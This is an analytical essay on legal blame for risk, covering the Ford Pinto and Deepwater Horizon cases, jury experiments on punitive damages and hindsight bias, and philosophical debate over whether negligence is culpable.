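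The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.8 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge thought punitive damages of 44 times the compensation were excessive, and gave Grimshaw a choice between $3.5 million in punitive damages and a new trial. He accepted the $3.5 million. Both sides appealed, and the appeal court upheld that amount, which was about 0.045% of Ford's net worth.

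Ford mainly argued that "malice" meant a wish to injure someone, which nobody at Ford had. The appeal judges held that conscious disregard of probable injury to others was enough, a test the California Supreme Court had already applied to a drunk driver. Ford also objected that the trial judge had told jurors to consider disregard of "possible" results. A safer design is almost always possible, so on that wording nearly every design decision could count as malice. The appeal judges agreed that "probable" was the right word, but did not think the mistake had affected the verdict, because Grimshaw's lawyers had argued that injury was virtually certain.

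The court justified punishment partly as a deterrent, because a manufacturer that only paid compensation might find it cheaper to keep paying than to remove the defect.

### What the popular account got wrong

Most people know the case through *Pinto Madness* (Mother Jones, 1977), a magazine article published before the trial ended. It blamed the car for at least 500 burn deaths and claimed that Ford had waited eight years to improve it because a cost–benefit analysis that put a price on human life showed that earlier changes would not be profitable. A companion piece (Mother Jones, 1977) printed these figures from a Ford memorandum.

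| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 × $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 × $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 × $700 | $1.5 million |
| Total benefit | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles × $11 | $137.5 million |

Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, checked this story against the record in his 1991 article *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. As the legal blog Overlawyered summarises his findings, the memorandum was about fires after rollovers in American cars generally, not rear-end collisions in Pintos. Ford's analysts had prepared the figures for the federal safety regulator, which had supplied the $200,000 value for a life, and not to estimate what Ford might have to pay in lawsuits. The trial judge excluded the memorandum, so the jury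 in Grimshaw's case never saw it. The death toll was also much lower than the magazine had claimed. WardsAuto's *My Somewhat Begrudging Apology To Ford Pinto* gives Schwartz's figure as 27.

These corrections remove the most notorious evidence, but Ford still had the failed crash tests and the report on delaying the remedies. Schwartz's findings are more relevant to how much worse Ford was than its competitors. At the trial, Ford tried to introduce Washington State statistics to show that fires were no more common in Pintos than in other cars. The judge excluded them because they would prove little and might prejudice and confuse the jury. The appeal court upheld that ruling, partly because the statistics covered few Pinto fires and included later, modified cars.

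The result of the memorandum's calculation also depended heavily on the value it placed on a life. All else equal, the $11 alteration would have been worth making if Ford had valued a life at more than about $690,000, or roughly $5 million in today's money. The US Department of Transportation now uses a figure above $13 million.

### The Deepwater Horizon ruling

The Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig working for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from the well beneath it and exploded, killing eleven workers. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Carl Barbier, a federal judge in New Orleans, tried the question of fault without a jury and ruled on 4 September 2014.

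He criticised a series of BP's decisions, including its failure to run a test on the cement meant to seal the well. The most striking mistake came on the last evening, after the crew released the pressure in the drill pipe to check the seal. The gauge should have stayed at zero, but it showed 1,400 pounds per square inch. The people on the rig explained the reading away and accepted the test. Shortly before nine o'clock, BP's supervisor mentioned it by telephone to an engineer in Houston, who told him that a proper test could not give that result. Neither ordered another test, and the well blew out within the hour.

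BP argued that gross negligence requires a culpable state of mind. Barbier held that, under the Clean Water Act, an extreme departure from the care required is enough. He also found that BP had been reckless, so it would have lost even under its own definition. He assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean, which owned the rig, and 3% to Halliburton, which had supplied the cement. He found the other two companies only negligent and enforced clauses in which BP had agreed to bear some of their liabilities.

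The finding against BP mattered most for a civil fine owed to the government. The maximum was $1,100 for each barrel spilled, but $4,300 if the spill resulted from gross negligence. In January 2015 Barbier put the spill at 3.19 million barrels, so the finding raised BP's maximum fine from about $3.5 billion to $13.7 billion. Before he set the fine, BP agreed to pay one of $5.5 billion as part of a settlement of about $20.8 billion with the federal government and five states. That was about $2 billion more than the maximum fine for ordinary negligence.

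Yet BP did not have to pay punitive damages. In that part of the country, an employer owes them under maritime law only if the reckless conduct came from its policies or from officials senior enough to make policy. The supervisor and the engineer were too junior. In *Grimshaw*, by contrast, two of the managers who knew about the crash tests were vice-presidents.

### Viscusi's mock jurors

A cost–benefit analysis may have harmed Ford's reputation even though the jury never saw it. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, the economist W. Kip Viscusi (2000) tested whether jurors punish companies for doing such analyses. He gave almost 500 jury-eligible people an account of a car accident. The versions differed in whether the manufacturer had analyzed the risks before deciding against a safety improvement and, if so, what kind of analysis it had done.

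Punitive awards were more frequent when the company had carried out an analysis. Jurors punished a company more if it used sound methods, following the procedures of government agencies and putting a higher value on a life. Viscusi's explanation is that jurors used that value as an anchor, or starting point, when they chose an award.

If one manufacturer had used $600,000 per life in Ford's calculation and another had used $200,000, both would have rejected the $11 change. Jurors would probably have made the first company pay more, even though it valued its customers' lives three times as highly. This is perverse, because a company that values life more highly installs more safety features.

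Viscusi saw the same reaction in real trials. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had compared fire risks with the cost of design changes. The trial judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion. Another jury had awarded $250 million against Chrysler after a six-year-old boy was thrown from a minivan when its rear door opened. Chrysler had considered a stronger latch that would have cost $100,000 for tooling and $0.50 per vehicle. Viscusi suggests that jurors wrongly compare the 50 cents with the child's death, instead of comparing the total cost of the safety measure with the total harm it would prevent.

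He is right about the comparison, but it may not have misled the jurors in this case. The latch would have cost $600,000 for a million minivans. If a life is worth $10 million, the latch would be worth installing even if it prevented only one death per 17 million minivans. Chrysler could defend its decision only if the danger was smaller than that, and it maintained that there was no significant risk. An appeal court threw out the punitive award in 2001.

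In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun replied that Viscusi's result was unsurprising after the uproar over the Pinto. He repeated the popular story that Ford rejected an $11 change to each Pinto because of a cost–benefit analysis. Jurors may come to court with the same story in mind.

People who read a short account alone are in a different position from a jury that has heard months of evidence, but discussion may not cure the problem. Feigenson reports in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of a 2002 book that Viscusi co-wrote about some twenty jury experiments, that punitive awards became larger and more variable when people deliberated. The US Supreme Court declined to rely on that research in 2008 because Exxon had paid for part of it while facing a large punitive award over an oil spill. Lempert had already argued in *Juries, Hindsight,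 and Punitive Damage Awards* that related experiments by Viscusi and a colleague did not justify taking punitive damages away from juries. The direction of Viscusi's result is believable, but the size of the effect in real trials is uncertain.

### Is a company safer if it never looks?

Punitive damages usually require conscious disregard of a danger, and the best proof is the company's own study. Suppose the manager of the chemical plant calculates that the second filter would cost more than the harm it would prevent, and reasonably leaves it out. If a neighbour dies, a lawyer can show the jury a document in which she put a price on his life. A manager who left out the filter without doing the calculation would be no more careful, but the lawyer would have no such document to show.

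A company that fixes every danger it finds has little to fear from its records. The risk of punishment falls on companies that measure a danger and reasonably accept it, and on those that measure it and behave badly. If neither can predict how a jury will judge it, both have a reason to measure less. Viscusi's experiments do not show how many companies do so. Companies also have reasons to investigate, since untested products can fail and regulators ask questions.

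Viscusi argues that courts should judge a company on its decision, not on having analysed the risk. In his view, a sound analysis showing that a safety feature cost more than it was worth should rule out punitive damages, and even a finding of negligence. This rule would protect the manager who left out the second filter. It would be too generous to a company that chose convenient figures, so a court would still have to examine the probabilities and the value of life used in the analysis. The rule also assumes that a company may weigh its own savings against a stranger's safety, an assumption that is also the main objection to the Hand formula.

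Better instructions to jurors are unlikely to be enough. *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi, 2002) found that mock jurors could not or would not follow instructions designed to produce efficient awards, although awards did vary with how lawyers presented the economic analysis. Judges may do better. In Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, a sample of state judges made fewer errors than jurors and were less inclined to expect zero risk. Kansas already leaves the amount of punitive damages to the judge. Since 2003 the US Supreme Court has discouraged punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation, so the original award to Grimshaw would almost certainly not be upheld today.

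The law can also penalise a company for failing to discover a danger. Manufacturers have a duty to test their products, and a court that defines gross negligence as an extreme departure from care can penalise a company for skipping the tests, even without proof of what anyone knew. The *Restatement* also treats a person as reckless if he knew facts that made the danger obvious. But neither rule covers a company if only a difficult study would have revealed the danger.

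This gap matters most for new technologies, where the developer may be the only one able to do the study. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, observe that when AI companies acknowledge that people could misuse their systems, it becomes easier to prove that the misuse was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. He doesn't think courts or legislatures can solve this by adjusting the liability rules. He instead proposes regulation in advance, in which a government body or neutral experts make sure that developers investigate, so that a company can't protect itself by choosing not to look.

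## Is it fair to blame someone for a risk they never noticed?

A tort court need not decide whether anyone deserves blame before making a company pay for a danger it failed to discover, but a criminal court must, because a conviction condemns the defendant. In English law, a person who saw no risk has not been guilty of reckless criminal damage since *R v G*, but a doctor who saw no risk may be guilty of manslaughter. Philosophers of law are also divided on whether such blame is fair.

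### The case against blame

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan would abolish criminal liability for negligence. In *The Essence of Culpability*, a chapter of their book *Crime and Culpability* (2009), they define culpable acts as those that show insufficient concern for other people's legally protected interests. They argue that a person shows insufficient concern only by choosing to do something they believe endangers others, without good enough reasons.

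This view combines the Model Penal Code's top three grades into one. Knowledge becomes recklessness by someone who believes that the harm is almost certain, and purpose becomes recklessness for an especially bad reason. It also drops the requirement that a risk be "substantial". According to Simons's review of the book, *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, they would also punish only the last act of risk creation, so a poisoner would deserve punishment for serving the poison but not for buying it.

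Negligence does not fit this scheme. Alexander and Ferzan's case for excusing negligent people, which they set out in the next chapter, *Negligence* (2009), is known as the control argument:

1. People deserve blame only for what they control.
2. A person controls whether he runs a risk only if he can choose whether to run it.
3. He cannot make that choice if he is unaware of the risk.
4. A negligent person is unaware of the risk, so he does not deserve blame for running it.

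On one view, we cannot be "morally culpable for taking risks of which we are unaware" (quoted in a review on the legal website Jotwell).

Alexander and Ferzan apply their view to a hard case of their own. Two parents are giving a dinner party for people who could help their careers. They leave their small child in a bath with the water running while they greet the guests, correctly believing that they have time to get back. Then they forget, and the child drowns. Alexander and Ferzan conclude that the parents are not culpable, because once they had forgotten the child, they had no power to make themselves remember.

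Critics answer that the parents were already reckless when they left the child, since one of them could have stayed. Alexander and Ferzan reply that their example stipulates that leaving was not reckless. This saves the argument but makes the example less realistic. David Dolinko, another law professor, doubts their claim that people have no power to remember what they have forgotten. He says that if he forgot a lunch date with his wife and told her he had had no power to remember it, she would think he was making a bad joke.

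Michael Moore and Heidi Hurd, in *Punishing the Awkward, the Stupid, the Weak, and the Selfish* (2011), consider what else a negligent person might be blamed for: an unused capacity to notice the risk, a defect of character, an earlier failure to cure that defect, or flawed practical reasoning. They find no single ground that covers every case, and conclude that negligence is a leftover category whose members have little in common. We may think less of a selfish or scatterbrained person for his character, but a court has to judge what he did.

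In *The Innocence of Negligence*, Hurd (2016) extends this to tort and argues that courts should admit that negligence liability is a kind of strict liability. That admission would be less of a problem for tort law than for criminal law, because tort law's main purpose is compensation.

### Unused abilities

H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, argued in an essay first published in 1961 that people can have control over their conduct without being aware of the risk. When somebody breaks a vase and says "I just didn't think", we usually answer that he should have thought. Hart considered this answer reasonable because thinking before acting is an ability, and people have abilities even when they are not using them. On his account, the state may punish a person for negligence if he failed to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and if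 he himself had the capacity and a fair opportunity to take them. The 14-year-old girl with learning difficulties who set fire to a garden shed would have been acquitted under the second condition.

Craig Agule explains the sceptics' reply in *Minding Negligence*, using a fatal crash near Houston in 2008. Jeri Montgomery was talking on her phone as she drove and realised late that she was passing the entrance to the highway. She cut across a pickup truck, and the collision threw her car into a third vehicle, whose passenger died. A jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. The sceptics argue that Montgomery could never have chosen to notice the danger, because if she had already realised that her driving was dangerous, she did not need her capacity to notice, and if she had not, she had no reason to use it.

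The trouble with this reply is that nobody chooses to notice things. A good driver checks her mirrors from habit, without first deciding that there might be something to see. A reckless driver doesn't choose whether the thought of danger occurs to him, either. Alec Walen makes a similar point in *Crime, Culpability and Moral Luck*. Suppose two drivers have both decided not to pay much attention, and the danger happens to occur to only one of them. If both drive on, Alexander and Ferzan would blame only the driver who thought of the danger, though they insist elsewhere that luck should not affect blame. They can answer that only that driver made a bad decision about the danger. But both drivers had already decided not to pay much attention, and that decision also deserves some blame if they knew it was risky.

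Joseph Raz, Hart's former student, tried to explain responsibility for negligence without asking whether the person could have done otherwise. In *Responsibility and the Negligence Standard* (2010) and a later book, he argued that we are responsible for what results from our powers of reasoning, including when they malfunction. His example is a driver who forgets to check his brakes and runs into the car in front. The driver was not asleep or drugged, which would have suspended those powers. Remembering the brakes was also within his "domain of secure competence", the range of things he can do easily and reliably. The crash is therefore his responsibility, though it might not be if he had forgotten because of dementia.

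Raz thought that people have reason to want this responsibility. If we told the driver that nobody could expect him to remember his brakes, we would be treating him as disabled. But he can be responsible in this sense without deserving blame, because he may have an excuse.

### Why the person failed to notice

Greenberg argues in *But What Does that Say About Me?* that neither Hart nor Raz explains why a negligent person's lapse reflects badly on him. He borrows an objection from the legal theorist Andrew Simester that although someone who lacks the ability to notice a danger is blameless, it does not follow that someone who has the ability and doesn't use it is to blame.

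He illustrates this with *State v. Williams*, a 1971 case from Washington State. A Native American couple's baby had an infected tooth, which became gangrenous and killed him. The parents thought he only had a toothache. They also feared that the authorities would take him away if they went to a doctor, and officials at the time did readily put Native American children into care. The couple had sought medical help for him before, so they had the relevant capacities, and the court convicted them of manslaughter. A rich couple with the same abilities might miss the same signs because they were absorbed in planning a party. They would seem much more blameworthy for the same mistake because of why they failed to notice.

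Findlay Stark argues in *Culpable Carelessness* (2016) that culpability is insufficient concern for other people's interests, and that a careless person can show it without being aware of the risk. A conviction condemns the defendant personally, so the wrong must be clearly linked to the person. Alexander and Ferzan also start from insufficient concern, and disagree with Stark only about whether people can show it without making a choice. Everyday life suggests that they can. As Greenberg points out, people forget engagements with someone they don't really want to see, and fail to notice that they are talking over others because they are intent on being right.

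Greenberg combines the two approaches, holding that a person is culpable for a lapse if it falls within his competence and also shows ill will or too little good will. Marcia Baron objects to the second condition, since we normally treat someone who does wrong as culpable unless she has an excuse. But then we need to know what counts as an excuse. A follower of Hart could say that the Williamses had no fair opportunity to notice, but unless he can explain why not, he is only restating his view that they were blameless.

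### A parent, a doctor and an engineer

These theories come apart over three people whose carelessness kills somebody:

- A father means to drop his baby at nursery on the way to work. Giving a friend a lift disrupts his routine, he drives straight to the office, and the baby dies in the hot car.
- A doctor sees a feverish child with a rash that any competent doctor would recognise as a sign of meningitis. She misses it and sends him home.
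- An engineer chooses a safety valve for a chemical plant and never asks whether it works in freezing weather. It jams one winter, and a worker dies.

| | Father | Doctor | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander and Ferzan | Blameless | Blameless | Blameless, unless she sensed a danger |
| Hart | To blame, if he had a fair opportunity to remember | To blame, if she was capable of recognising the rash | To blame, if she was capable of asking |
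| Raz | Responsible, but may have an excuse | Responsible, if diagnosing it was within her competence | Responsible, if asking was within her competence |
| Stark | Blameless, if he cared enough | Depends on why she missed it | Depends on why she never asked |

The father is the sceptics' best example, and Stark's approach also excuses him if he loved the child and took ordinary care. His case is harder for Hart, because a healthy adult can remember that his baby is in the car. Some philosophers blame people for such lapses. George Sher imagines a mother who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, gets caught up in a dispute there for hours and forgets the dog. Sher thinks she is blameworthy, but Greenberg thinks it is the kind of slip a conscientious person might make.

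Still, if the father shrugged and said he had no control over his memory, we would be appalled. In *Negligence and Culpability*, a reply to Alexander and Ferzan, Mitchell Berman argues that a person can be blameworthy, so that others may reasonably reproach him, without deserving to suffer punishment. The baby's mother could be justified in blaming the father even if the state would be wrong to imprison him.

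The doctor is a problem for Hart and Raz if she missed the rash because she never properly learned to recognise it. On their view, the less she knows, the better her excuse. Their defenders can trace the blame back to her decision to practise without the necessary knowledge. Agule doubts that this answers the sceptic. If she knew then that she was a danger to patients, she was reckless. If she did not, her earlier failure was also negligence, and blaming her for it needs the same defence. Tracing may still work for many professionals, because they learn from examinations and supervisors what they can't do.

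A competent doctor who gets 99.9% of diagnoses right will still get about ten in 10,000 wrong, even though she was capable of getting each of those ten right. In *Nobody's Perfect* (2019), Ori Herstein treats negligence as an unwitting failure to do something within one's competence, but accepts that some failure is unavoidable. That is a reason to doubt that one ordinary mistake deserves blame, even if the result is terrible.

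Stark's approach gives an awkward verdict if the doctor is devoted to her patients but bad at her job. On that approach, it seems the anaesthetist in *Adomako*, who overlooked the loose tube, should have been acquitted if he cared about the patient. Defenders could reply that nobody who cared enough would have gone so long without checking the tube. But if a bad enough lapse always proves a lack of concern, concern no longer explains which lapses are culpable. Defenders do better to accept that a few caring but incompetent professionals should lose their licences and pay compensation without going to prison.

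The engineer poses the biggest problem for Alexander and Ferzan, because their theory favours people who are too incurious to think about danger. They can reply that few engineers are completely unaware of the danger. Ferzan argued in 2001 that a person who senses that her conduct is dangerous is reckless, even if she hasn't spelled out why. An engineer who knew that she was fitting an untested valve might well be reckless on this view, but one who simply assumed that all valves work in the cold would not be.

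Agule's own solution is that many negligent people do have a guilty state of mind, because they are thinking about the facts that make their conduct risky, even if they never conclude that it is risky. Montgomery, for example, was managing a phone call and a sudden lane change. If the engineer had the winter temperatures and the valve's specifications in front of her, she too was working with the facts that made her choice dangerous. Agule's view resembles the *Restatement*'s wider test of recklessness in tort. It works less well for the father, who had forgotten the one fact that mattered.

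Punishing the engineer could also be useful. The threat of punishment can't make her respond to a danger she hasn't noticed, but it can persuade her to adopt a checklist beforehand. This reason for punishing her applies whether or not she deserves it, so it doesn't answer the sceptics, who argue that she doesn't.

### Why awareness still matters

If people can deserve blame for risks they never noticed, it is unclear why the law treats recklessness as worse than negligence and usually requires it for serious crimes. Greenberg addresses this challenge, raised by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, in *Awareness and the Recklessness/Negligence Distinction*. In *The Moral Neglect of Negligence*, Shiffrin (2016) thinks that lawyers and philosophers regularly understate the moral importance of negligence, partly by treating it as much less serious than malice.

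One answer is that awareness of a risk rules out most innocent explanations for taking it. A manager who knows that a gas leak may kill her neighbours and ignores it to save money has shown how little she cares about their lives. A manager who never noticed the leak may be callous, badly trained, exhausted or unlucky, and a court has to find out which. Jurors can easily get this wrong, especially when a child has died and the defendant is unsympathetic. So although some people who fail to notice a risk may be to blame, the chance of error is a good reason to require awareness for most serious crimes, and to punish unaware people only for gross lapses in dangerous work they have chosen to do.

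## Do ordinary people and jurors see the same grades of blame?

In experiments, ordinary Americans would punish a careless person who never noticed the danger less than a reckless person, but clearly more than someone who caused an accident despite taking every care. Alexander and Ferzan, by contrast, would treat the careless person as blameless. Participants have much more trouble telling recklessness from knowledge, a distinction that can add decades to a sentence.

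### Sorting guilty minds

The Code's grades are of little use unless jurors can tell them apart. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) found only three earlier studies that had tested whether ordinary people could, and their results conflicted. In 1992 researchers gave 46 students at the University of Washington several versions of the same stories. The students reliably distinguished only intention from negligence, and reading jury instructions did not help. A few years later Paul Robinson and John Darley found that people assigned more punishment at each step from negligence up to knowledge, much as the Code assumes. But their participants read every version of a story in a row, which made the differences easy to notice.

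Shen and colleagues recruited 1,326 adults from 47 states online, leaving out anyone with a felony conviction. They wrote 30 stories about a man named John, each in five versions that differed only in the sentence about his state of mind: purposeful, knowing, reckless, negligent or blameless. Each participant saw only one version of any story. In one story, John drops some wooden planks on a bike trail and two bikers crash. In the reckless version, he knows there is a substantial risk of this but leaves the planks there because he wants to start his carpentry. Nine criminal law professors put 84% of the versions in the intended grade.

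Some participants rated how much punishment John deserved, from 0 to 9, without seeing any legal definitions. At every level of harm, they punished purposeful acts more than negligent ones, and negligent acts more than blameless accidents. But they punished knowing and reckless acts about equally. The ratings for these two differed significantly in only six of the 30 stories, and in one of those six, participants punished the reckless act more. Giving other participants the definitions from Colorado's jury instructions made no real difference, even when the definitions stayed on the screen throughout.

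A separate group of 201 people named John's state of mind with the definitions in front of them. They correctly identified blamelessness 88% of the time and purpose 78%, but knowledge only 50%, negligence 48% and recklessness 40%. Guessing among the five options would have been right about 20% of the time.

Mistakes of this kind matter most in homicide cases. In Colorado at the time, a knowing killing could mean a mandatory sentence of 16 to 48 years, while a reckless one carried two to six years, and the judge could choose probation instead. In most states either side can ask the judge to let the jury consider the lesser offence, so jurors often have to decide whether a killing was knowing or reckless.

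### What better wording changed

The wording of the definitions could be at fault. Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The Language of Mens Rea* with another 1,613 people. They first simplified the definitions. They defined a reckless person as someone who "is aware of a substantial risk", dropping the Code's phrase "consciously disregards" and its requirement that the risk be unjustified. Participants then recognised recklessness 47% of the time, up from 40%, and negligence 63% of the time, up from 48%. But their recognition of blameless accidents fell from 88% to 78%.

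Next the researchers changed the wording of the stories. When they replaced "realizes it is very likely" that harm will occur with "realizes there is some risk" of it, correct answers rose from 42% to 70%. Averaged over all the phrases for recklessness, the best result was 59%, and in most of the remaining errors people mistook recklessness for knowledge. A judge who told jurors that recklessness means awareness of "some risk" would probably confuse them less, but would also widen the crime, because the Code requires a substantial risk.

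Even when people could more easily tell knowing acts from reckless ones, they did not increase the difference in punishment between the two.

| John's state of mind | Shen and colleagues: correctly identified | Ginther and colleagues: average punishment, 0 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 78% | 5.7 |
| Knowledge | 50% | 4.9 |
| Recklessness | 40% | 4.8 |
| Negligence | 48% | 3.4 |
| Blameless | 88% | 1.4 |

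So confusion is only part of the explanation. Many people seem to see the difference between a practically certain harm and a likely one but don't think it matters much. One reason may be that it is a difference of degree, whereas a person either wants a harm or doesn't, and either notices a risk or doesn't. But the stories tested only some of what recklessness involves, because the researchers made sure that John never had a good reason for what he did, except when he was blameless. The results therefore can't show whether people would distinguish the chemical plant manager, who was cutting costs, from the hospital manager, who took the same risk for her patients' sake. Real jurors also have to work out a defendant's state of mind from evidence, and they discuss it with one another before deciding.

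According to *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, which reports five studies, lay people can understand "knowingly" and "recklessly" differently depending on whether the instructions also mention an alternative mental state. A defendant's chance of conviction might then depend on which lesser offences the lawyers asked the judge to include.

In 2018 *Decoding Guilty Minds*, by members of the same team, reported better results for what a defendant knows about facts, such as whether a bag contains drugs. With little or no training, participants applied the Code's grades largely as its drafters expected. But they tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment where legislatures and courts usually require knowledge.

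These findings don't settle which grades are right. The public gave negligence 3.4 and a blameless accident 1.4, which puts it on Hart's side against Alexander and Ferzan, but they could reply that the public is wrong. Popular ideas of blame have been wrong before. Shen and colleagues mention an early English rule under which the authorities destroyed property that had injured someone, and public support for the rule would not have made the property guilty. Likewise, knowledge and recklessness may not be equally bad even though people punish them alike.

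If jurors can't apply a distinction reliably, two defendants with the same state of mind may receive very different sentences. Shen and colleagues suggest clearer definitions or, if those fail, dropping the distinction, at least in homicide. They also see a case for keeping it, since a middle option may stop jurors from convicting people who were merely careless. Making the two punishments more similar would keep that option and reduce the effect of jurors' mistakes.

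### When people call a risk intentional

People also describe some risks as intentional when the law would not. Ginther and colleagues report a 2012 study in which an employer sent a workman to do an emergency repair and the workman was electrocuted. The employer did not want him hurt, and the researchers varied how likely the employer thought an injury was. Thirty-five percent of participants concluded that the employer had acted intentionally even when the employer's estimate was only 3%.

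Their view is closer to German conditional intent than to the American tort rule of substantial certainty. The same study is relevant to the firm that knows its heaters will kill somebody but not whom. People were no less likely to call a harm intentional when the person causing it didn't know who would be hurt, at least when the group at risk was limited. The *Restatement* also allows a finding of intention in that kind of case. The study does not show how people would judge a firm with a million customers.

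A bad result can make an act look more deliberate. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who starts a programme for the profits, knowing that it will harm the environment and not caring either way. Most said that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme was going to help the environment instead, most said that he did not help it intentionally, though his attitude was the same. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* reports three experiments suggesting that people answer differently because emotion makes them more likely to call bad effects intentional, and because they can judge blame before they judge intention. A juror is supposed to decide what the defendant was thinking before deciding how much he is to blame, but an angry juror may decide on blame first.

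Most of these participants were American, but the third of the early studies, by the law professor Justin Levinson, compared students at Beijing University with students at Harvard and Berkeley. Each read about a crime committed by someone whose state of mind was unclear. In three of the four stories, neither group's answers matched the Code's predictions. On average, the Chinese students chose a more blameworthy state of mind, and they were more likely to convict for attempted murder. Students at three elite universities don't represent their countries well, so the study is better evidence that judgments vary than of how Chinese and American jurors would differ.

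Some distinctions seem very widespread. Shen and colleagues note that every ancient civilisation that left a record on the subject distinguished wrongs from pure accidents. The category of knowingly causing a result is much newer. They trace it to an American treatise of the 1830s, and its newness may be one reason ordinary people don't find it obvious.

### Knowledge and recklessness in a brain scanner

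Even if observers confuse them, knowledge and recklessness may be different states in the person who acts. Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, scanned people while they decided whether to carry a suitcase that might contain contraband. Sometimes they knew that it did, and sometimes only that there was a risk. A machine-learning program predicted from the scans which situation each person was in "with high accuracy". Three of the researchers, Jones, Montague and Yaffe, add in *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* that the order in which people received the information also mattered.

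The experiment suggests that the law's distinction between knowledge and recklessness corresponds to something in the mind of the person deciding. It doesn't give courts a test, because nobody scans smugglers as they cross the border, and a scan made months later would show what a smuggler was thinking during the scan. It also can't show that knowledge is worse than recklessness. Brain activity probably also differs between a person who sees a 10% risk and one who sees a 60% risk, yet the law may call both reckless.

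### Judging a precaution after the flood

The people who read about John always learned what he had caused, and they punished him more when the harm was greater. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested directly whether knowing the result changes how people judge a decision. They asked 76 Stanford undergraduates to apply the Hand formula to a drawbridge in Duluth. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ an operator through the winter to raise the bridge if the river threatened to flood. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

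Everyone heard essentially the same evidence from six witnesses. A meteorologist said the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past sixty years, though never as high as the new bridge. One group acted as city planners deciding whether to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors, who also learned that the city had hired nobody and that, in the bridge's first winter, a loose barge and ice had jammed beneath it and flooded a bakery.

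Only 6 of the 25 planners (24%) would have hired the operator, but 15 of the 26 jurors (58%) found the city negligent for not doing so. The judge warned a third group about hindsight and told them to imagine how events could have turned out differently. These instructions made almost no difference, since 14 of those 25 jurors (56%) still found the city negligent.

The sample was small and the participants did not deliberate. The case was also close. Five dangerous years in sixty is about 8%, so a small change in a person's estimate could reverse the verdict. The effect may be weaker when a risk is plainly large or tiny. The jurors also may not have been the ones who misjudged the probability, since Kamin and Rachlinski admit that people may underestimate disasters that have not happened yet.

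A flood is also evidence about how often the river floods. Suppose a juror thinks there is an 80% chance that the yearly risk is 5%, and a 20% chance that it is 20%. Her overall estimate is 8%, so she would not hire the operator. A flood in the first winter is four times as likely if the higher figure is right, so seeing one makes the two possibilities equally probable and raises her estimate to 12.5%. Her reasoning is rational, but it doesn't show that the city was negligent, because negligence depends on what the city could reasonably have believed before the flood.

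According to *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, jurors are prone to two errors. Hindsight bias makes a bad result seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias leads people to assume that anyone who causes an accident has been careless. A risk estimate written before the accident might correct hindsight bias, although Viscusi's mock jurors punished companies for having made such estimates. It would do less to correct outcome bias, since a juror could accept the estimate and still feel that somebody must have been at fault.

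### Does moral luck survive a comparison?

These errors may explain much of moral luck. In 2019 the philosophers Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery published experiments on pairs of people who behave identically, except that one happens to cause serious harm. When each participant judged only one of the pair, those who read about the harm gave harsher judgments of blame, wrongness and punishment. They also thought the harm had been more likely and the behaviour more negligent. When participants judged both people, the great majority blamed them equally, though the result still affected judgments of punishment more than judgments of blame.

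On this evidence, most people who considered two equally reckless racing drivers together would blame them equally, even if some still wanted a longer sentence for the one who killed somebody. This supports the view that blame should not depend on results. Michael Moore and others who think it should can object that comparing cases side by side invites people to be consistent, whatever they really think. Robinson and Darley's participants faced a similar prompt. But the objection does not explain why people who saw only one case disagreed about how likely the harm had been. Those who saw the case where harm occurred seem to have been harsher partly because they thought the person had taken a bigger risk, which is a mistake about the facts and not a belief that luck should count.

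Like the people who saw only one case, a jury hears about one defendant, usually after something has gone badly wrong, and not about the drivers who took the same risk and got home safely.

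## Do these grades show that risk cannot be judged by outcomes alone?

Most people who compare two equally reckless drivers blame them equally, even if only one killed somebody. This suggests that we should judge a risky act by its expected harm at the time, not by the harm that followed. But the five managers at the chemical plant all create the same expected harm, and a court would not blame them equally. So expected harm may not be enough for judging blame either.

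The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls the general question here the mixture appraisal problem. Moral theories usually start with acts whose results are certain, such as shooting a man through the heart, but most real acts have several possible results, each with its own probability. The question is how a theory should judge these acts, given how it judges acts with certain results.

Consequentialists, who hold that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences, usually judge risky acts in one of two ways. Some judge the act by what actually happens. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), Hansson imagines a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under one very heavy load. On this view, if nobody reinforces the bridge and it holds, the decision not to reinforce it was right, a conclusion few people would accept. The view also doesn't help the engineer,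 who has to decide before knowing whether the bridge will hold. The usual alternative is to judge by expected value, which works like expected harm but counts benefits too. A 1-in-10 chance of killing someone is then exactly five times as bad as a 1-in-50 chance.

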